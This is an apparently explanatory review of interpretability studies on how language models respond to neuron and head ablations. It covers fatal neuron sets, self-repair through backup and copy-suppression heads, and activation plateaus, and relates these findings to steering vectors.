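How small can a disabling lesion be? Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the answer in 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used "neuron" broadly, for a single activation in any of a layer's components, and looked for the critical ones in two steps:

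- They fed the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia 100 times, each time adding random noise to the input vectors. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average.
- They set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold.

In every model, 3 to 45 neurons were enough. These neurons were mostly in the first and last layers, at the point where the MLP writes its output to the residual stream. The Llama-3 family gives the clearest comparison across sizes.

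| Model | Neurons in total | Neurons in the fatal set | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62 million | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 125 million | 4 | 13.4 | 380,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 226 million | 5 | 10.9 | 1.5 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.1 billion | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of neurons grows about eighteenfold, while the fatal set grows from four neurons to seven. The damage is as bad in the largest model as in the smallest. Guessing evenly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000. These damaged models do worse because they put high probability on wrong tokens. The damaged Llama-3.3-70B answered every question with a string of backslashes and scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried.

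The collapse is also sudden. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any one of the four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. In a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, the researchers asked for the capital of France and removed three critical neurons one by one. The probability of "Paris" was 74% after the first removal and 46% after the second, and it remained the top answer both times. After the third, its probability was 0.0005%, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher. A test that checked only the top answer would have detected no damage until the third removal.

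This pattern looks like limited redundancy. Any one of the four neurons is enough to keep the small Llama model working, though less well. Qin and colleagues suggest that the surviving neurons partly compensate for the missing ones, but their experiment can't distinguish self-repair from duplicate signals. In either case, the model's tolerance of losing three of the neurons didn't predict what happened when it lost the fourth.

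Silencing neurons at random rarely hits such a set. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, silencing up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity only gradually. Ranking neurons by the gradient of perplexity, a measure similar to those used in some pruning methods, also failed to identify the critical ones. A search for weak points can therefore make a model look robust because it ranked neurons by the wrong measure.

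### Do larger models have larger fatal sets?

The steady growth in Llama-3 doesn't appear in the other families. In Qwen2.5, the fatal sets for the seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters contained 3, 11, 5, 10, 4, 45 and 3 neurons. In Gemma, the set shrank from nine neurons at 2 billion parameters to three at 7 billion. Later training can matter as much as size. When DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter model by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct further, the fatal set fell from seven neurons to three, a larger change than the increase of three across the whole Llama-3 family. This drop is in tension with a separate finding by Qin and colleagues that models keep the same critical neurons after fine-tuning.

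The search may cause part of this irregularity. It removes neurons in ranking order, so any harmless neurons ranked above a critical one count towards the total. The figures are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest fatal set. Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four neurons in the two smallest Llama models and found that all four were necessary, but the 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B could include many that don't matter.

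Whether a model counts as collapsed also depends on the threshold. Those 45 neurons raised Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity from 7.4 to about 100, which is serious damage but far below the millions seen in Llama. When the researchers required a hundredfold increase instead of a tenfold one, they found no sufficient set among the first 1,000 neurons. In Gemma-7B, by contrast, three neurons raised perplexity by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Qwen2.5-72B's perplexity rose from about 10 to 22,400, or roughly three orders of magnitude, although the paper's abstract attributes an increase of more than 20 orders to a 72-billion-parameter model.

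So the number of neurons it takes to disable a model shows no reliable trend with size. Within Llama-3, that number falls as a share of all neurons, from about 6.4 to 0.6 per 100 million, but only because the total grows much faster than the number it takes to disable the model.

### How many heads does a specific deficit take?

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a search for deficits narrower than collapse in 11 models. The researchers asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They trained a classifier to distinguish normal speech, several types of aphasia and machine gibberish. Then they removed each attention head individually, ranked the heads by how strongly the resulting answer resembled a chosen type of aphasia, and removed heads in that order until the classifier gave that type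 a probability above 50%. Finally, they restored the heads whose removal turned out to be unnecessary.

In the single-head removals, average robustness increased with model size. Removing one head left the classifier's score for the Cinderella answer unchanged for 7% of heads in Pythia-1B and 91% in Pythia-2.8B. In Llama 2, the share was 55% at 7 billion parameters and 82% at 13 billion. The newer Qwen3.5 models were much more sensitive. The answer stayed the same for 1 of 336 heads in the 2-billion-parameter model and 64 of 896 in the 9-billion-parameter one. That could mean that newer models have less redundancy, but these models also use a different mix of attention mechanisms, and a longer answer has more chances for a word to change.

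The number of heads needed for a deficit shows no such trend. The table gives the results for the Pythia family, with the Cinderella story first and the sandwich recipe second.

| Model | Heads in total | Any aphasia | Broca's aphasia | Wernicke's aphasia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 8 / 15 | 27 / 35 | 13 / 9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 19 / 13 | not found / 316 | 12 / not found |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 1 / 1 | 66 / 128 | 63 / 18 |
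| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1 / 4 | 578 / 13 | 1 / 14 |

In Pythia-2.8B, 91% of heads made no difference to the story when removed alone, but removing one particular head was enough to make the story sound aphasic. In Pythia-6.9B, the number of heads that had to be removed to produce a deficit ranged from 1 to 578, depending on the deficit and the task.

Each count depends on a single answer, so it is weak evidence of lasting abilities. The one-head Wernicke lesion in Pythia-6.9B only just crossed the classifier's threshold, with a probability of 50.5%, and had no effect on the average log-probability of correct answers in two MMLU subjects. After the 578-head lesion, the model got none of 15 short comprehension and repetition items right, down from six. Even the larger lesions rarely produced a stable deficit. Across all the models, those aimed at Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended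 type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. Most of them did damage language in general, so they had side effects well beyond the one answer used in the search.

### Is a steering vector more like random or targeted damage?

A simple calculation shows how a model can be very robust on average and still have a severe worst case. Suppose that random damage silences each neuron with probability *p*, and that the model collapses only if all *k* neurons in one critical set fail. The chance of this is

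*P*(collapse) = *p*<sup>k</sup>.

If damage silences a random 2% of neurons, it silences all of a critical set of four about once in 6 million tries, and all of a set of seven about once in 780 billion. Going from four critical neurons to seven, as in Llama-3, therefore makes this accident about 125,000 times less likely. But someone who knows which neurons to target has to silence only three more. The calculation leaves out gradual damage and any other fatal sets, but it explains why extra copies protect much better against random damage than against targeted damage.

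Robustness to random lesions is therefore good evidence that a model will tolerate scattered faults, but poor evidence of how it will respond to changes selected for their effect, such as steering vectors. A developer derives a steering vector from examples of the target behaviour, then often tries several layers and strengths and keeps the combination that works best. A random vector of the same length has not been selected this way, so a large model's robustness to random vectors may not extend to useful ones.

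The researchers in the language impairment study also steered the same models, which allows a direct comparison with lesions. They built difference-of-means vectors from the transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, and added them at one layer. For each task they used the smallest strength that produced the intended type of aphasia, or the most effective setting if none did. On prompts not used to choose the setting, the classifier recognised the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers, but in only 1 of 139 answers after lesions. The vectors acted on something that the models use across many prompts, whereas most of the lesions only disturbed one answer.

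The fatal sets of critical neurons show how much damage a tiny, well-aimed change can do, but they don't show that an ordinary steering vector is likely to do nearly as much. Qin and colleagues picked neurons to cause as much damage as possible, while a developer picks a steering vector to change one behaviour and usually rejects settings that produce gibberish. Zeroing a neuron also erases its signal completely, whereas a modest steering vector shifts many signals by a small amount.

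## How do networks compensate for damage, and do larger ones do it better?

When part of a language model stops working, other parts often make up some of the loss. Larger models don't seem to be better at this. On the one task where researchers have compared sizes at equal damage, the smallest models made up the whole loss and the largest made up less than half of it.

Some of this compensation may come from parts that oppose a signal even when the network is undamaged, and have less to oppose once the signal is gone. If so, the same parts would also oppose a signal added by a steering vector.

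### How researchers found self-repair

Researchers first saw self-repair in 2022, in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. Kevin Wang and colleagues were studying the standard test about Mary and John (the name task), in which three attention heads, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When they ablated the name movers, other heads took over.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well these backups work using the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The margin was 2.57 in the intact model, and ablating all three name movers changed it by only 0.28. But ablating the eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

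McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In their examples, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Kevin Wang's team had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

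Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, whereas Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. They ablated one head at a time and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, in models of several families and sizes. But the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without a head that had been helping. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

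### Where the compensation comes from

Four mechanisms account for most of what researchers have described. In the first, backup heads do a job when the usual heads don't. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can respond to the same cue in the residual stream, such as a sign that a name should come next. Normally the earliest of these heads supplies the name and removes the cue. If an experimenter ablates that head, the cue stays in the stream and a later head responds to it. In support of this idea, the backup heads in GPT-2 Small also move names on ordinary text, and they do so in the name task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Not every job has backups, and heads that attend to the previous token, for example, don't seem to undergo self-repair.

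The second mechanism is reduced suppression. Some heads, called copy-suppression heads, attend to a name the model is about to predict and lower that name's logit. When the heads that retrieve "Mary" stop working, the copy-suppression heads have a weaker signal to act on and subtract less. The logit for "Mary" then falls by less than the missing heads contributed, although nothing has replaced them.

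MLP neurons can do the same through what researchers call erasure. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds *x* to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, for a net effect of 0.3*x*. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3*x* instead of *x*. Much of this compensation can be concentrated in a few neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. The helpful neurons also change with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

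The fourth mechanism is the final normalisation. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides it by a smaller factor and everything left in it counts for more. If *S* is the factor before the ablation and *S′* the factor after it, and no other component reacts, the correct token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S′*) × Δdirect effect.

Suppose the logit is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and the factor shrinks so that *S*/*S′* = 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in the length of the stream offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

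### An account of the damage

If larger models repaired themselves better, the same damage would change their output less. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the name task with six Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Before any damage, each model ranked the correct name higher on at least 99% of prompts, with an average margin of about 4 to 5 logits.

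They first identified the heads that retrieve the correct name, then ablated the ones that contributed most to the margin. They compared the deficit *D* (the direct contribution lost) with the output harm *H* (how far the margin actually fell), using three more quantities:

- *R*, the release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtracted.
- *B*, the net backup response, is the change in the direct contributions of all the other heads and MLP layers, including any that got worse.
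- *N* is the change due to the final normalisation.

These fit together as

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*.

The equation divides the difference between the expected and the observed harm among its sources. It is true by definition, so it doesn't test any theory of self-repair. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, for example, the output lost 0.97 logits less than the heads had contributed. Backup responses accounted for 0.51 logits of that difference and released suppression for 0.32, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation.

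Comparing models fairly required equalising the deficit instead of the number of heads, because the ten strongest heads contributed about 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another. A copy-suppression head can release only as much suppression as it was applying. If a model can release 0.4 logits, that makes up for all of a 0.4-logit deficit but only a tenth of a 4-logit one, so a model could look bad at self-repair just because it had lost more.

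Gupta and colleagues interpolated between ablations of different sizes to estimate each model's output at a deficit of exactly 0.5 logits. Without compensation, every margin would have fallen by 0.5. Pythia-410M made up about 0.55 logits, which left its margin slightly higher than before the damage. Pythia-12B made up only about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the deficit, so its margin fell by about 0.38.

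The smallest model had more suppression to release, because its copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits from the margin, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model.

### A drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters

Gupta and colleagues then ran a separate experiment on 2,000 new prompts, using ablations set in advance to cause a deficit of about 0.8 logits. The table gives the results in logits, with negative harm meaning that the margin rose.

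| Pythia model | Deficit *D* | Release *R* | Backup *B* | Normalisation *N* | Harm *H* | Share of deficit repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
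| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

Repair seems to drop abruptly with model size rather than decline steadily. The three smaller models repaired the whole deficit, and the three larger ones repaired between a third and a half of it. Released suppression accounted for most of the repair only at 410M. At 1B and 1.4B, nearly all of the repair came from the backup response, which then shrank between 1.4B and 2.8B. A loss of suppression can therefore explain why the 410M model differs from the others, but not why the 2.8B model repairs so much less than the 1.4B one.

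Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models need suppression because they overshoot. In the four smallest models, the correct name's margin over the other name was higher partway through the network than at the output, as if later layers were correcting an excess. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was highest at the output. They suspect that larger models form the answer more directly and so have less suppression to release. However, the overshoot depends on the measure. When they compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead, the average score was highest at the output in every model.

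### Larger models still have working backups

A small net backup response could mean that the larger models have no useful backups, or that useful changes in some heads cancel harmful changes in others. To find out which, Gupta and colleagues identified the heads whose contributions rose most after the damage and held them at their outputs from the undamaged model. This would have made little difference if the changes in those heads had not been protecting the answer. In a further test, they held the copy-suppression heads fixed at the same time.

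| Pythia model | Deficit | Harm, all heads free to respond | Harm, backups held fixed | Harm, backups and suppression held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The 12B model does have working backups, since holding them fixed raised the harm by 0.30 logits, about twice the increase in the 410M model. With suppression also held fixed, the harm exceeded the original deficit in the three largest models and reached twice the deficit in the 2.8B model. This can happen because the ablated heads also supplied information to later components, which work less well without it.

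In the 12B model, changes in all the remaining attention heads added up to only 0.07 logits of repair, much less than the 0.30 that the backups were worth. Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may have got worse and cancelled most of the benefit, but they haven't tested this. The repair was also spread across more heads, with 34 accounting for at least 90% of the positive response in the 12B model, compared with one in the 1B model.

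Another experiment shows that backup heads and copy-suppression heads react to different things. Gupta and colleagues left the retrieval heads working but blocked their output from reaching selected later heads. Copy-suppression heads subtracted less, much as they do after an ablation. Backup heads barely changed, so they probably react to some wider change in the network rather than directly to the missing signal.

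### How far the result extends

The pattern also appeared when Gupta and colleagues quantized the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits instead of ablating the heads. The share of the deficit that reached the output, *H*/*D*, rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B. In OPT, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. The rise in Pythia was uneven, and two mid-sized Pythia models never reached the target deficit of 0.5 logits.

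When Gupta and colleagues pruned half of the eligible attention heads at random, repair was around zero, with no clear trend in model size. They then searched up to 200,000 random selections for the three that removed the most top retrieval heads. In those three, repair declined as models grew. An effect of size therefore appeared only when pruning mainly damaged heads needed for the task.

These results come from one task with 30 sentence templates and from two older model families. Each size has only one trained model, so the step between 1.4B and 2.8B could be due to particular training runs rather than size. The researchers always left the copy-suppression heads intact, whereas ordinary compression might damage the parts that do the repairing.

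### Why a larger model can repair less and still be easier to prune

Many pruning studies found that larger models lose less, which seems to contradict these results. But the harm depends on two things:

harm = deficit × (1 − share repaired).

Gupta and colleagues gave every model roughly the same deficit and compared what share of it each model repaired. Pruning studies instead remove the same fraction of each model, which may cause a much smaller deficit in a larger one.

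Suppose that when half of a small model is pruned, some circuit loses 1 logit and the network repairs 80% of that, leaving a net loss of 0.2 logits. A large model has more parts that the task doesn't need, so the same pruning makes the circuit lose only 0.2 logits. The network repairs just 30% of that, leaving a net loss of 0.14. The large model has the smaller net loss even though it is worse at repair. If the circuit lost 1 logit in both models, the net loss would be 0.7 in the large model and 0.2 in the small one.

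This explanation fits both sets of results, but it was not tested in either. It is plausible because good pruning methods keep the deficit small, and SparseGPT does some of the repair itself. Steering does neither, so if a steering vector disturbs a circuit that another task needs, how well the network repairs that circuit may matter more than how many redundant components it has.

### Compensation as a fixed opposing gain

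Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that certain components always counteract a signal in proportion to its strength. In their view, ablating the signal removes this opposition, and researchers mistake the change for repair when the network isn't reacting to the damage at all.

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two states, with the signal and without it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to

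*a*(*λ*) = *m* − (*λ*/2)Δ,

where *m* is the average of a neuron's values on the two statements and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. At *λ* = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At *λ* = 0 it is halfway between the two and has no information about which statement is true, and at *λ* = −1 it has the value that belongs to the other statement.

They then measured how much 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the correct verdict at each setting. Their proposed rule is a straight line:

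*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*.

Here "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and *γ* is the gain, or how strongly the direction responds to them. A direction with a positive *γ* passes the core signal on, while one with a negative *γ* opposes it and is what Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight.

A neuron in Mistral-7B shows how a counterweight, which works against the correct verdict, can look like a backup. The neuron contributes about −0.39 logits on its own, and the core signal normally adds its gain of −0.40, for a total of −0.79. When the core signal is neutral, the neuron contributes only −0.39. An ablation study would count this 0.40-logit recovery as self-repair, even though the neuron applies the same function in both cases.

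### How well the counterweight rule fits

A backup that switches on at a threshold should contribute a constant amount until the signal falls below that threshold, then jump, whereas a fixed gain should produce a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line for each direction to three settings (1, 0 and −1) and used it to predict the results at two settings in between. The typical error was 9% of the direction's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new settings, depending on the model. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a gain that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

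Directions also tended to have larger gains when their input weights aligned better with the core neurons' output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This suggests the connection exists before any damage, although the same measure predicted a direction's ordinary contribution about equally well.

The evidence that the relationship is exactly linear is weaker. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error on the new settings, and most of the responses levelled off beyond *λ* = −1. Each point is also an average over hundreds of pairs of statements, so it could change smoothly even if a neuron switched on at a different threshold for each pair.

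Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task in GPT-2 Small by swapping the signals of two name movers. Seven of the ten known heads in later layers followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. One of them, a copy-suppression head, had a gain of −0.89, while the next largest was −0.13, so the rule works best for a head already known for suppression. Five backup heads also followed it, but with much smaller gains.

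Gong and colleagues instead see the backup heads as dormant parts that become active after damage. They tried to distinguish the eight known backups from GPT-2 Small's other heads. Standard measures of importance in the intact model scored at most 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing each head's importance before and after they removed the name movers raised the score to 0.941. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so these backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

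However, a head that looks dormant could still have a fixed gain. Suppose it contributes +0.4 on its own and has a gain of −0.4. In the intact model the two cancel, so the head contributes nothing, but once the signal is gone it contributes 0.4. To distinguish this from a real switch, researchers would have to reduce the signal gradually on individual prompts. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component that had no gain in the intact model and became active only after damage would contradict their account, and they haven't ruled out such components.

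On the best-supported view, fixed gains explain released suppression and probably much of MLP erasure, but it is still unclear whether they also explain backup heads. The backup response was also the main one that weakened from the smaller to the larger Pythia models.

### Would the same gains oppose a steering vector?

A fixed gain should dampen increases in a signal as well as decreases. Suppose each unit of a signal adds 1 to a target logit and counterweights subtract 0.3. Ablating one unit then lowers the logit by 0.7 instead of 1, which looks like 30% repair. Adding one unit with a steering vector raises it by 0.7 instead of 1, so a developer needs about 1.4 times the strength to get the full effect. This is an inference, because Ahmad and colleagues weakened and reversed the core signal but never raised it above its normal level.

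In one test that comes close, they trained a steering vector to push the models towards the wrong verdict and applied it at every layer. Many of the directions that had opposed the correct verdict, or done nothing, now supported it. Of the 31 directions compared, 15 did so under the steering vector, under the original swap of core signals, and under both at once. The vector reversed the verdict on both true and false statements only in Qwen2.5-7B. An added signal can therefore trigger some of the same opposition, at least when it pushes against an answer the model already favours.

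The other mechanisms should affect steering differently. Backup heads respond when something is missing, so they should resist only attempts to suppress a behaviour. Normalisation's effect would often reverse, because a large added vector usually lengthens the residual stream.

If opposing gains weaken with size, as released suppression did between Pythia-410M and the larger models, larger models should be easier to steer. Side effects should also grow, because a disturbance that accidentally reaches another circuit would meet less opposition and do more harm there. Whether the side-effect ratio gets better or worse depends on what the gains oppose. It improves if the model loses opposition specific to the target behaviour, because a smaller intervention is then enough, but doesn't change if the lost opposition weakened every signal equally.

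At least some of the opposition between neighbouring layers does not depend on content. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) found that the cancellation between them comes almost entirely from damping that random directions also receive. A steering vector may therefore meet resistance in the next layer whatever behaviour it represents. However, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) relates corrections between neighbouring layers to self-repair and copy suppression, which suggests that a layer might oppose particular content.

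Instruction tuning, as well as size, may affect how well a model compensates for damage. In three of the four model families that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the base model restored a larger share of the lost verdict than the instruction-tuned model did. In Mistral, the base model restored about 25% and the instruction-tuned model 8–11%. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of size only in base models, but developers mostly steer instruction-tuned ones.

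Larger models may also be better at recovering gradually over many tokens. McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B openly corrected itself in 3.8% of steered answers, and that smaller models did so less often. This slower recovery could therefore increase with size even if repair within a single step declines.

The opposition may also have a limit. Most of the responses levelled off once Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core signal past full reversal, so counterweights might offset much of a weak steering vector but a smaller share of a strong one.

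## How far can activations be pushed before the output changes?

A small push to a language model's activations usually changes the output very little, but a slightly larger one can change it a lot. The region around a natural activation where pushes have little effect is called an activation plateau. No one has shown that larger models have wider plateaus, and the two most detailed studies cover only models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

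### Measuring a plateau

Adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. To study direction alone, researchers rotate the activation and keep its length fixed. If *h* is the activation and *u* is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it, the rotated activation is

*h*(*θ*) = cos *θ* · *h* + sin *θ* · ‖*h*‖ · *u*.

The researchers replace the original activation at an early layer with *h*(*θ*), run the rest of the model, and record how far a late layer or the output moves from its undisturbed value. At *θ* = 90°, nothing of the original activation remains.

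Adding a steering vector of length *a*‖*h*‖ at right angles to an activation *h* turns the activation by arctan(*a*). A vector half as long as the activation turns it by about 27°, and one of equal length turns it by 45°.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel first reported in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024) that a model's output can stay nearly the same while an activation changes a lot. They rotated the last token's activation in GPT-2 Small towards random directions, and the next-token predictions barely changed until about 40°. An added vector would have to be 84% as long as the activation to turn it that far. When they started from a random point instead of an activation the model produces, the predictions began to change at once, so the robustness depends on the starting point.

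*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested more realistic imitations, built from the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that splits a model's activations into features called latents. The best imitations copied how often the latents in a real activation are active and the angles between them, but real activations still had flatter plateaus. A steered activation is also partly artificial, so it may be less protected against a second disturbance than the original was.

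### MLP layers create the plateaus

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced plateaus to the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and moved the activation in steps from one text's value to the other's. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed at their averages, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. A version of the model without normalisation had almost the same plateaus, so normalisation isn't necessary for them either.

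The plateaus build up gradually, with each layer making the flat parts flatter and the jump between them steeper. A disturbance at an early layer passes through more of these layers, so it produces a stronger plateau than one halfway through the network, where developers often steer. Plateaus measured from the first few layers therefore probably overstate how well a model resists an ordinary steering vector.

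### Sensitivity depends on direction

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that plateaus were shorter toward another real activation than in a random direction. Heimersheim has since become less confident in this result, because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that purely random directions have much less effect than random directions that match the statistics of real activations. Much of the difference in plateau length may therefore come from the choice of random directions.

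Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made a stricter comparison, between two directions and mixtures of those two. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the median response at the second-to-last layer over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the response reaches a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive one.

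They tested three kinds of candidate feature direction:

- 33 contrastive directions, which are differences of means between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home";
- directions found by searching for the largest effect on later layers, a method called MELBO;
- the SAE latents that were most active on ordinary text.

The controls were random directions, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and average differences between unrelated texts. The last control is computed in the same way as a contrastive direction, but without the shared concept.

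### What the exponent *p* means

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the results for each pair with

(sin *θ* cos *φ* / sin *θ*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>p</sup> + (sin *θ* sin *φ* / sin *θ*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>p</sup> = 1.

Here *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> are the angles at which each direction alone breaks the plateau, and *θ* is the angle at which their mixture does. The mixing angle *φ* runs from 0° (only the first direction) to 90° (only the second), and 45° is an even mixture.

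Suppose the two directions are equally sensitive. For an even mixture, the equation then simplifies to

sin *θ* = 2<sup>1/2 − 1/p</sup> · sin *θ*<sub>1</sub>.

If *p* is 2, the factor is 1 and the mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone, so only the total size of the push matters. If *p* is greater than 2, the mixture has to go further. At *p* = 2.4 the factor is 1.06, so if each direction breaks the plateau at 40°, the mixture breaks it at about 43°. As *p* grows without limit, the factor approaches 1.41 and the angle approaches 65°. In that limit, the plateau breaks only when the push along one of the two directions reaches that direction's own threshold.

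The last column of the table applies this formula to the average exponents.

| Type of direction | Mean *p* | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
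| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The model responds differently to the candidate features than to their mixtures, and the difference is small but consistent. Contrastive directions had an average *p* above 2 in all five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, and at other layers. When the researchers gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, *p* fell from about 2.4 to 2.

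The true effect may be larger, because a contrastive direction only approximates the feature the model uses. In a small artificial network whose features the researchers knew exactly, *p* was between 3 and 3.4, which means an extra push of 12–15%. When they used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features, *p* fell to between 2.3 and 2.6.

The effect could also grow with the number of directions, though the study fitted the formula only to pairs. If the formula extends beyond pairs, a disturbance spread evenly over *k* equally sensitive directions has to be *k*<sup>1/2 − 1/p</sup> times as large as one along a single direction to break the plateau. At *p* = 2.4, that is 21% larger for ten directions and 47% for a hundred. A steering vector concentrated on one feature would then change the output more easily than diffuse noise of the same size.

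Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the results as error correction. If a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, each active feature also produces small activations along other features' directions, and the network has to suppress these while letting real features through. A response with *p* = 2 can't favour that many directions at once. But plateaus could also reflect a general robustness learned in training, or layers that return activations to the region they normally occupy. A high *p* also isn't enough to identify a feature, since in preliminary experiments a search for the directions with the highest *p* found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

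### Basins around natural activations

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that layers return disturbed activations to familiar regions. The researchers rotated activations through a full circle and passed each point through one or more layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They measured how much the activation's length grew and its speed, which is how far the result moved for each small step around the circle. Where speed is low, the layers draw neighbouring points together relative to the rest of the circle. A basin is a low-speed region around an activation.

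Natural activations grew moderately in length from layer to layer, while synthetic ones, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance, often shrank. At the best layer in each model, growth alone separated the two with scores of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural ones. This suggests the network was moving them into more natural regions, although growth is only an indirect sign of that.

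The circle between two natural activations also crossed a barrier of high speed, which means that the layers push the two activations apart. Most synthetic pairs shared one basin with no barrier. Seeing this difference required tracking the activations through several layers, which fits the finding that plateaus build up gradually.

### Steering as a move between basins

If natural activations occupy separate basins, a steering vector that is too weak leaves the activation in its original basin, where later layers can undo much of the change. A stronger vector moves it into the next basin, and one that is too strong can overshoot.

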